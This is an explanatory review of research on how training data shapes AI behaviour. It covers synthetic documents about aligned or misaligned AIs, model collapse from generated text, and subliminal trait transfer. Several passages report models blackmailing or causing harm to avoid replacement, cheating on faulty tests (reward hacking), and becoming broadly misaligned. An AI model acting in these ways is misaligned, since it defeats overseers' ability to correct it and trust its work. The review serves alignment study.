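Guessing would score 50% on a two-choice test, so the unfiltered model's 45% shows only a slight preference for the aligned option. Some of its wrong answers may have had nothing to do with disposition. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, and Tice and colleagues corrected for this by asking every question in both orders. A model that always picks the first option then scores exactly 50%. If a model answers by position on a share b of the questions, and otherwise picks the misaligned option at a rate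 m, its score is:

misaligned choices = b/2 + (1 − b)m

A model that chooses the misaligned option 20% of the time when it responds to content will choose it 35% of the time overall if it answers half the questions by position instead. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias, which could explain part of its 14-point gap with the filtered model. Position bias can't explain the effect of adding misaligned documents late in training, which raised the rate to as high as 74%.

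The questions also have obvious answers. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A low score therefore shows that a model picks the approved answer when given both options side by side. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks, in which a model uses tools and has to identify the ethical problem itself, would be more realistic, but their models were not capable enough for them.

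Tice and colleagues tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These reduced misaligned choices far less than the scenario documents did. This may be because most of a novel is plot and scenery, but the scenario documents also resembled the test much more closely.

### Results after post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models in the same way, on about two million example conversations followed by DPO. They also trained versions that saw synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. These late versions saw about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions, with and without an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

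| Training text | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned documents at the end | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 46% | 43% |

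The aligned documents still made a large difference. A developer could get most of the benefit by training an existing base model on them, which is far cheaper than pretraining a new one.

The result for misaligned documents fits the hypothesis poorly. When the model saw these documents throughout training, it ended up choosing the misaligned option less often than the model that never saw them. When it saw them late in training, it stayed worse than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues point to Li and colleagues' 4chan experiments, in which early exposure to toxic text made a model easier to correct. That could explain the final figures, but the base model's misaligned choices had already begun to fall sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents. Tice and colleagues have no good explanation for this. They trained only one model of each kind,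 so chance may have contributed.

The table also omits the open OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 3 7B, trained without any of these documents, chose the misaligned option 15% of the time without the instruction. Its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B, chose it 8% of the time with the instruction, slightly less often than the model trained on aligned documents. Tice and colleagues used OLMo 3's post-training data but left out its reinforcement learning stage. More thorough ordinary training can apparently achieve similar scores on this test, and nobody has shown how much adding aligned documents to such training would help.

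The benefit survived another 730 million tokens of harmless training on quiz questions and Python exercises, after which the models chose the misaligned option about as often as before. But training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and every model became broadly misaligned. After the financial training, the model with aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. None of the four models consistently resisted misalignment better than the others.

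### The cost in ability

After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven general tests, compared with 45% for the model trained with aligned documents throughout and 47% for the model with them added late in training. Most of the four-point loss came from easy science questions, where accuracy fell from 85% to 74%, and everyday physics, where it fell from 66% to 55%.

The good examples may not have caused the loss. When Tice and colleagues added the same documents to the filtered corpus, the scores on those two tests were 84% and 66%, although school mathematics fell from 35% to 24%. The model trained on misaligned documents also did badly in physics, at 54%. This variation probably reflects differences between training runs as well as the documents. A company would want to repeat the runs before accepting even a small loss of ability in a commercial model.

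### Whether to filter out writing about AI risk

If models imitate the AIs described in their training data, developers have a reason to remove stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive or overpower people. The main evidence for doing so comes from the model that Tice and colleagues trained on filtered data. Tice and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, also see a case for removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor models.

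The main argument against filtering is that a model needs to learn what can go wrong. Many of the aligned documents show an AI considering a harmful action, recognising its appeal and rejecting it. The filtered model had seen almost no examples of an AI facing such a decision, so it probably hadn't learned the considerations involved. In a personality test, the filtered base model showed more signs of traits such as narcissism than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the filtered model having learned too little about how an AI should behave, which made its answers closer to guesses.

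Ignorance could also make later training riskier. Developers sometimes mistakenly reward a model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A model that knows about reward hacking can recognise the cheating as a known fault in the training setup, while one that doesn't has less basis for judging what the reward implies about how it should behave elsewhere. A model without this knowledge would also be less useful to safety researchers and to officials who want advice on AI policy.

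Filtering may not remove the most serious danger either. A capable system could learn from history or business books that power and secrecy help people achieve their goals, and apply that lesson to itself without having read anything about AI.

Combining filtering with good examples added little in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Among models trained with aligned documents throughout, filtering reduced misaligned choices from 9% to 4% before post-training. After post-training, the filtered model made slightly more misaligned choices than the unfiltered one without the instruction (16% against 13%) and slightly fewer with it (7% against 9%). Supporters of filtering can argue that even a modest reduction in bad conduct is worth having, but this benefit is small for deleting more than 9% of the pretraining text. Removing only the details of monitoring and testing would take out much less text,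 but no experiment has measured the effect of that alone.

### Trials on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a trial of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. It then used reinforcement learning to train all three to reason about mathematics and code. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

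On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. This order did not hold in more realistic tests. In conversation, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tasks where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding problems that test whether a model will cheat, the three had similar average scores.

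OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model more aware of alignment as a subject, whichever choice the AI in the document made. This might also help explain why Tice and colleagues' misaligned documents had some benefit. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. OpenAI regards the results as preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

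Anthropic had more success with documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs. These cut the rate of blackmail in its blackmail scenario from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. The stories did not deal with blackmail specifically, so they resembled the test less closely than Tice and colleagues' documents resembled theirs. They were also fiction, which had little effect in the smaller models.

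Synthetic documents may work best when they explain the behaviour that later training teaches. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to prefer certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. Both copies were trained on the same cheese examples, but the first went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

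They then used the method on a more serious problem. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by causing harm. They wrote documents explaining why a model should not act out of fear of being replaced, and followed them with example conversations. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced misconduct nearly as much. In one of the models, conversations alone eventually worked as well as the combination, but only when the researchers used many more of them and included the reasoning behind each answer.

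Explaining the reasons for rules in the documents also helped. Some models trained on rules alone misused them to justify harmful actions, in 20% of cases for one model. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%.

### The September 2026 stress test

The later examples that Li, Wichers and colleagues used all agreed with the documents. A company's post-training data is unlikely to be so consistent, and Baines and colleagues tested the effect of examples that don't all agree with the documents.

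Researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. One set of documents described dispatchers that follow a charter. The charter requires a crew to be skilled enough for the run and to have made fewer than three runs that week, then favours crews that have had the least work that year. Another set described dispatchers that pick the cheapest crew. After midtraining on one of these sets, each model learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the charter required a different crew from the cheapest one.

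The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model trained on this version followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. When 2% of examples favoured the charter, the profit-seeking model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

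The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 showed which motive the dispatcher was supposed to have. Still, real post-training data probably contains some examples that reward the wrong conduct, and the developer may not know which.

The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time knew its rules about equally well and endorsed them about equally often in conversation. A developer who checked only what the model said about the charter would therefore have missed the change in its behaviour.

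Baines and colleagues also tested whether models can learn rules from documents when later examples never demonstrate them. This matters because no developer can demonstrate good conduct in every situation. The examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models followed those five whether or not they had trained on charter documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions of dispatchers who followed them.

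A second invented world gave a worse result. Models first trained on documents about "Python 4", an imaginary programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They then trained on programs that demonstrated four of the language's eight unusual rules, and used the other four less often as this training went on.

The effect of charter documents also depended on the type of post-training. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

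Most of these results come from one training run per condition, and choosing crews for imaginary ships is a narrow task. Baines and colleagues used published methods and expect the leading companies to have better ones. Their results fit Li, Wichers and colleagues' findings reasonably well, since both suggest that documents work when later examples support them. Of the two, only Baines and colleagues show how little contrary evidence it takes to undo the effect.

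### Animal welfare, false biology and reward hacking

In April 2026, Brazilek and Tidmarsh reported training Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. They chose this topic because ordinary post-training hardly deals with it, which makes the effect of new documents easier to see. On a 26-question test, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a copy trained on questions and answers expressing similar views. The documents had an advantage in this comparison because they were much longer and gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens to learn from.

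The advantage did not last. After 2,500 samples of ordinary assistant training, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%. Tice and colleagues' models kept their advantage through far more post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest the order of training may explain this difference, because they added their documents to a model that had already been through post-training, while Tice and colleagues started with base models.

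In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI used false biology documents for a different purpose, to make a filtered model's knowledge even less reliable. This worked no better than filtering alone, so inventing false facts is not an obvious substitute for finding and removing the true ones.

The reward-hacking trial concerned a belief models already hold. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, explicitly asking Claude to cheat on programming tasks kept the cheating from leading to wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could provide the same protection in advance in *Shallow Beliefs*. They generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find faults in their tests, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. Reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests then taught the model to cheat.

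The documents seemed to have worked, as the model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than cheating models trained without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Asking for the cheating in the prompt prevented the wider misconduct, as it had for Anthropic.

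Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with bad intentions. To test this, they wrote another 19,000 documents claiming that models that cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. After the same reinforcement learning, the new model judged actions by their consequences more often. Documents may therefore be better at creating a new association than at breaking an old one, although the evidence comes from one model and one set of programming problems. If that is right, it should be easier to teach a model that a new assistant is trustworthy than to persuade it that AIs in general are.

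## Model collapse from training on generated text

Rewritten pages, reflections and stories about admirable AIs add model-written text to a corpus, and web crawls add more from pages that people wrote with AI. The next model trains on this text and may then generate training text for its successor. Developers already do this deliberately, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

The loop has three steps. A developer trains a model, has it generate text, and trains the next model on that text. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the corpus in each round as a mixture:

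corpus = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × text from the latest model

When λ is 1, each model trains only on text generated by the one before it. Model collapse is the loss of diversity and accuracy that can build up over repeated rounds of this training.

### Why rare text disappears first

Suppose a very simple model copies the word frequencies in its training text exactly. One word has a probability of 0.001, and the model generates 1,000 words for its successor to learn from. The word should appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is:

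(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a rare word is missing from the text used to train the next model, that model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it. A word ten times as common has only a 0.004% chance of disappearing in the same round.

The words that remain also drift in frequency. If a word appears twice instead of once, the next model treats it as twice as common. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that a loop like this eventually produces a single word over and over. Each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so the word in the example has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate that the time until a word disappears is roughly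 proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. Real language models lose words less abruptly because they give some probability even to words that were very rare in their training data.

Quantities that vary continuously, such as the length of a document, lose their spread instead. Suppose each model fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to n samples from the model before it. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable. The variance of that curve is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small by a factor of (1 − 1/n) on average. After g generations:

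expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵍ × original variance

With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 generations. A typical run keeps only about 13%, but the average is higher because a few runs have unusually large variance.

Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the average variance across runs constant, but a typical run still retains only about 36% of its original variance. Random errors shrink the variance in the same way that a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with the correction, the variance eventually falls to zero.

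Larger samples slow the collapse. With a million samples per generation, 100 generations would reduce the expected variance by only 0.01%. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to erase the common features of a web-sized corpus, but it could erase a fact that appears on only three pages. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter to marginalised groups. Toxicity filters already remove these groups' writing too often.

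Sampling is only one source of error. A model may also be too simple to represent its data, or its training procedure may favour some patterns over others, and more samples would not eliminate either problem.

### The first experiment on language models

Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each 64-token passage from the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial corpus, which was the same size as the original. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

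Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34, where lower is better. When later models trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It was still well below 115, so these models had learned something. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance dropped only slightly.

The text itself deteriorated more obviously. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Discouraging repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

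As expected, the later models lost variety, increasingly generating text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. But they also generated some text that the first model would almost never have produced, so collapse adds errors as well as removing rare material.

The experiment probably made collapse faster than it would be in practice. Each generation discarded at least 90% of the real articles. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the artificial corpus would have lacked variety even if the model had been perfect. But every passage started from a real article, which should have slowed the decline.

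### Replacing real text or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In one version of the training loop, each model's stories replaced the previous corpus, and in the other they were added to all the earlier data.

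Prediction loss on real test stories rose in each generation when generated text replaced the earlier training data, but stayed the same or fell when generated text was added to that data. This held for every model size and both levels of randomness tested in text generation, though less randomness sped up collapse when data was replaced. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows that a training loop can preserve its starting corpus, whatever the source of that corpus.

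Results for other kinds of data were mostly similar. A model of molecular shapes got worse with replacement but not with accumulation. With replacement, a model of human faces eventually produced only a single face. Accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with a different image model and much less data, in which quality fell quickly even with accumulation.

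The difference between the two loops is easiest to see when the "model" is just an estimate of an average. The first estimate comes from a batch of real measurements, and its error has variance v. The model then generates a new batch of the same size, scattered around its estimate.

If the new batch replaces the old one, the next estimate keeps the previous error and adds a new one with the same variance, v. After t rounds the total variance is tv, which grows without limit.

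If the new batch joins the old ones, it makes up only 1/t of the data in round t. Its error therefore moves the estimate by only 1/t as much. Variance depends on the square of the error, so round t adds v/t²:

variance after t rounds = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, or about 1.64, so the variance can never exceed about 1.64v, however long the loop runs.

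Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this for linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs. With d inputs, T data points per round and noise of variance σ², the starting error v is σ²d / (T − d − 1). *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the limit to a large family of standard statistical models.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could explain the benefit. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried a third loop that replaces the corpus each round with a newly generated one as large as the accumulated total. Round t then adds an error of v/t instead of v/t². The table shows the variance as a multiple of v.

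| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic corpus | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The middle column grows slowly but has no limit, and the language models trained this way also got worse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a purely synthetic loop stays stable only if the number of samples grows faster than this, which would soon become very expensive.

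### Which loop resembles practice

Accumulation is a more realistic assumption than replacement. Old web pages mostly stay available, and developers keep earlier crawls. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which looks more like adding to a corpus than replacing it. People also keep writing new text, which none of these loops includes.

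But a limit on the error only keeps it from growing indefinitely. In the example above, a developer who ignored all the generated data would have an error of v rather than 1.64v.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, study a loop in which each new batch contains both real and generated data, and the learner can't tell them apart. They call the generated share α. For estimating an average:

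- **α up to one half:** the error variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, the same rate as with purely real data.
- **α above one half but below 1:** it falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t²⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾. With α at 0.75, a hundred times as many rounds would reduce it about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.
- **α equal to 1:** it never falls, and approaches the 1.64v limit.

For some classification problems, the consequences are worse. Once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model, the usual method of choosing the classifier that best fits all the data can stop improving. Amin and colleagues describe other algorithms that continue to improve at any α, but they don't account for the computation required.

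They also show that when α is close to 1, giving extra weight to the first, purely real batch produces better estimates. A developer could do something similar with web text by repeating pages crawled before chatbots became common, but the model would learn less about recent events.

### Checking generated text before training on it

The loops described so far feed the model's output back into training unchecked. A verifier can improve the data by rejecting bad output, and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses when this works.

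Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, but a model's answers are scattered around 10.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A verifier that accepts any answer within 0.5 of the truth would accept about a third of them, and the accepted answers would average 10.04. A model trained on those answers would have less than a tenth of the original error. The new information comes from the verifier, which checks each attempt against the right answer but outputs only whether to accept it.

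The example also shows why the generator needs some randomness. If the answers had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the verifier would accept half of them, and those would average 10.42. The model would have almost no good answers to learn from. Sheen and Zhou find that a moderate amount of randomness gives the lowest error in their regression model, and that too much raises the error again.

A stricter verifier is not always better, because it leaves fewer examples to train on. When training updates only some of a model's parameters, as some fine-tuning methods do to save compute, the error can fall at first and then rise as the verifier becomes stricter. When training updates all the parameters and the verifier is strict enough, each round reduces the original error by a roughly constant factor, so the model improves instead of collapsing.

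Sheen and Zhou cite separate experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Amin and colleagues in which verified synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. For language tasks, Feng and colleagues kept the outputs whose wording overlapped most with known correct answers.

The theory assumes a verifier that measures errors exactly. Programs can be checked almost this well by running them, and mathematics problems by comparing the results with known answers. There is no comparable test of whether an essay is good, so developers judge essays with classifiers or other models, which have biases of their own. In place of an exact verifier, Han and colleagues train a small neural network to choose samples that bring the next model closer to the truth, but the network first needs labelled examples of good samples.

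### Filters with a narrow standard

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines a verifier whose reference data covers only part of the target distribution. A hospital, for example, might check synthetic patient records against those of its own patients and reject records that would be normal elsewhere.

They model this as a loop that always keeps the samples closest to a fixed target. Even if the developer keeps all the data from every round, the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. The original data can't prevent this because their share of the total shrinks each round. The variance falls roughly in proportion to t⁻ᵠ, where t is the number of rounds and φ tends to be larger when selection is stricter. If φ were 0.5, four times as many rounds would halve the remaining variance. The same mathematics applies when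 a developer deliberately selects the outputs that people prefer.

Qiao and colleagues trained their first image generator on real images. They then split those images unevenly among ten parties and used them only as references for the filter. In each round, the filter kept a quarter of the generated images, and training used a sample from everything kept so far. The table shows recall after ten rounds, here meaning how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover.

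| How images were selected | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the centre of a local reference | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Using references from all ten parties | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The narrow filter reduced variety on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts, but did better than random selection on the other two collections. Using all ten references worked best every time. The experiments therefore support using broad references more clearly than the claim that a narrow filter is worse than none.

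An invented example shows how repeated selection for positive sentiment could affect text. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of five kinds of document. Each model reproduces the mix it trained on, the developer runs the same sentiment filter on its output, and the next model trains only on what passes. In each round:

new share = old share × pass rate / average pass rate

| Kind of document | Pass rate | Share at the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
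|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obituaries | 20% | 20% | 7.4% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Complaints | 30% | 20% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| News reports | 50% | 20% | 18.5% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Recipes | 80% | 20% | 29.6% | 36.5% | 34.4% |
| Thank-you letters | 90% | 20% | 33.3% | 52.0% | 62.0% |

After one round, the corpus is more cheerful but still varied. After five rounds, recipes and thank-you letters make up 96% of it, and only one document in 3,000 is an obituary. The remaining obituaries would probably also be unusually cheerful. If half of every round's corpus came from the original unfiltered text, obituaries could never fall below 10%.

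The same arithmetic applies to any filter that always favors the same kind of text, such as polished writing. A developer can partly avoid the problem by filtering out only a specific kind of harmful text, which leaves the rest of the corpus unchanged.

The filter may also get worse if its training labels come from models trained on generated data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a related problem in statistics, where a researcher first selects the most relevant variables and then fits a model to them. In a dataset with 4,088 measurements of gene activity, Zhang and Chen replaced the real labels with ones generated by a chain of models. The selection step increasingly dropped variables that it would have kept with real labels, and the fitting step could not recover them. Accumulating data helps only if the relevant variables still rank above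 the others when the combined labels are used. Text filters could have a similar weakness, since developers often train small classifiers on labels from large models, but Zhang and Chen did not test language models.

### Detecting generated text in a corpus

Developers know which documents their own models wrote, but not which web pages someone else generated. They can look for signs of generated text before training, which is the aim of *SynthSentry*, a method from September 2026. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole corpus, or a large piece of one, using three measurements:

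- **Variety of vocabulary:** generated text tends to repeat the same words.
- **Rare phrases:** generated text contains fewer of them.
- **Agreement between models:** three small language models tend to agree more closely about how predictable a text is if a model wrote it.

The method compares these measurements with those of a reference sample from before generated text was widespread. With a single measurement, the score would be the number of standard deviations from the reference average. With three, the score also accounts for how the measurements vary together, so two that reflect the same oddity don't count twice.

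In tests with text from several small models, the scores ranked corpora by how much generated text they contained, even when the text came from a model family not used to develop the method. Choosing a threshold was harder because legal documents, medical notes and source code are naturally repetitive and can look generated. A simple threshold flagged clean text four times as often as intended. Setting a threshold for each subject, with better estimates of normal variation, brought the false-positive rate close to the target.

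It is less clear that removing the flagged text helps. Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned models on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy that removal could repair. Removing more text than was generated risked doing harm. They worked at a small scale, in English, and with text from a single round of generation, so the results are weak evidence about corpora that have been through several rounds of training and generation. Their reference sample will also become less representative as human writing takes up new subjects and expressions.

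A developer can also watch the trained model for early signs of collapse. Xie and Hu list a rising probability for common words, fewer distinct phrases, and worse performance on rare names and subjects. The worse performance on rare names and subjects might not show up in an average benchmark score.

### How much synthetic text is safe

Pretraining experiments have found synthetic text useful at shares ranging from about an eighth to four-fifths of the training data. In the largest comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rephrased, and new textbook chapters on subjects taken from web pages.

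At least in the larger runs, a mix with one-third rephrased text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training as web text alone to reach the same prediction loss. Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text, and textbooks on their own were clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%, but this figure is approximate because the detailed search tested 20% and 50% and nothing in between. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones.

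The difference between the two kinds of text is plausible because a rephrased page can carry over rare facts from the original, whereas a textbook chapter contains only what the generating model has already learned and happens to output. Text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a higher figure, with its 1.2-billion-parameter models doing best at a synthetic share of 60–80% and beating the baseline at any share from 10% to 90%. It measured benchmark scores, while Kang and colleagues measured prediction loss on varied human text, which should be more sensitive to lost variety. The 2026 paper too found that original web text was essential for common sense and varied language.

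*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best share of synthetic text was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one, both trained at the trillion-token scale. The larger model was tested only at 0%, 12.5% and 25%, so its optimum may be higher. Kang and colleagues found the opposite, with their larger models tolerating less synthetic text.

Commercial developers already train on large amounts of synthetic text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages, for a training mix of 20 trillion. If all of those tokens went into the mix, about 40% of it was synthetic. This example shows that a developer can train a large model on such a mix, but not that 40% is the best share or that it would remain safe over several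 generations of models.

Kang and colleagues trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, so their results don't show whether repeating the process over several generations is safe. The results are evidence against the most pessimistic prediction, made in an earlier theoretical study they cite, that even 1% synthetic text can cause collapse. Researchers also use "model collapse" to mean different things, from endlessly growing error to a loss of variety, so a corpus can be safe by one definition but not by another.

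Documents meant to improve a model's behaviour usually make up a much smaller share of the training data, about 1% or less in the experiments by Tice and colleagues and in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Rewriting harmful pages, as Maini and colleagues did, produces far more synthetic text. A developer who did this for every new model could limit the risk of collapse by rewriting the original human pages each time, instead of pages an earlier model had already rewritten.

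## Unwanted traits that pass through content filters

Using a model to rewrite pages or generate new ones can cause a second problem besides collapse. A model trained on that text can take on a trait of the model that wrote it, even if the text never mentions the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Content filters can miss such traits because every filter relies on the unwanted pattern being visible in the text. A blocklist needs a listed word, a toxicity classifier needs abusive wording, and a language model applying written rules needs a recognisable meaning.

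### Owls and numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in 2025 that a model's traits can pass through content filters to another model trained on its output. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue short lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student received no instruction about owls. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

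Cloud and colleagues also trained teacher models to behave badly in general. Student models trained on numbers from these teachers behaved badly as well, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Traits passed through computer code and worked mathematics problems too.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that models shown hundreds or thousands of the number sequences could not identify the trait.

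The sequences must still differ statistically from ordinary ones for the student to learn the trait from them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. Training small Pythia models on these lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer, so the number frequencies carried much of the trait. In OLMo models the figure was only 5–36%, and in the founding study, shuffling the numbers among a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's answers removed most of the effect. A filter could in principle detect such patterns, but its designers would need to know which numbers go with which trait in that particular model.

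### Why shared weights matter

A hypothetical model with two parameters, a and b, shows how training on numbers can pass on a liking for owls. Both parameters start at 0. The model's liking for owls equals a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Making the teacher like owls raises its a, and therefore a + b, to 1. A student trained to match the teacher's numbers must raise its own a + b to 1. Both parameters affect the numbers equally, so training raises each to 0.5, giving the student half the teacher's liking for owls.

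In a different model, the liking for owls might equal a − b. The same training would then leave it at 0.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives an approximation that shows why. Let t be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how a model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its parameters in the direction s = JᵀJt, and the overlap between the two changes is:

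s · t = |Jt|² ≥ 0

The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for that text. The proof covers a single small step and doesn't establish how much the student's behaviour will change.

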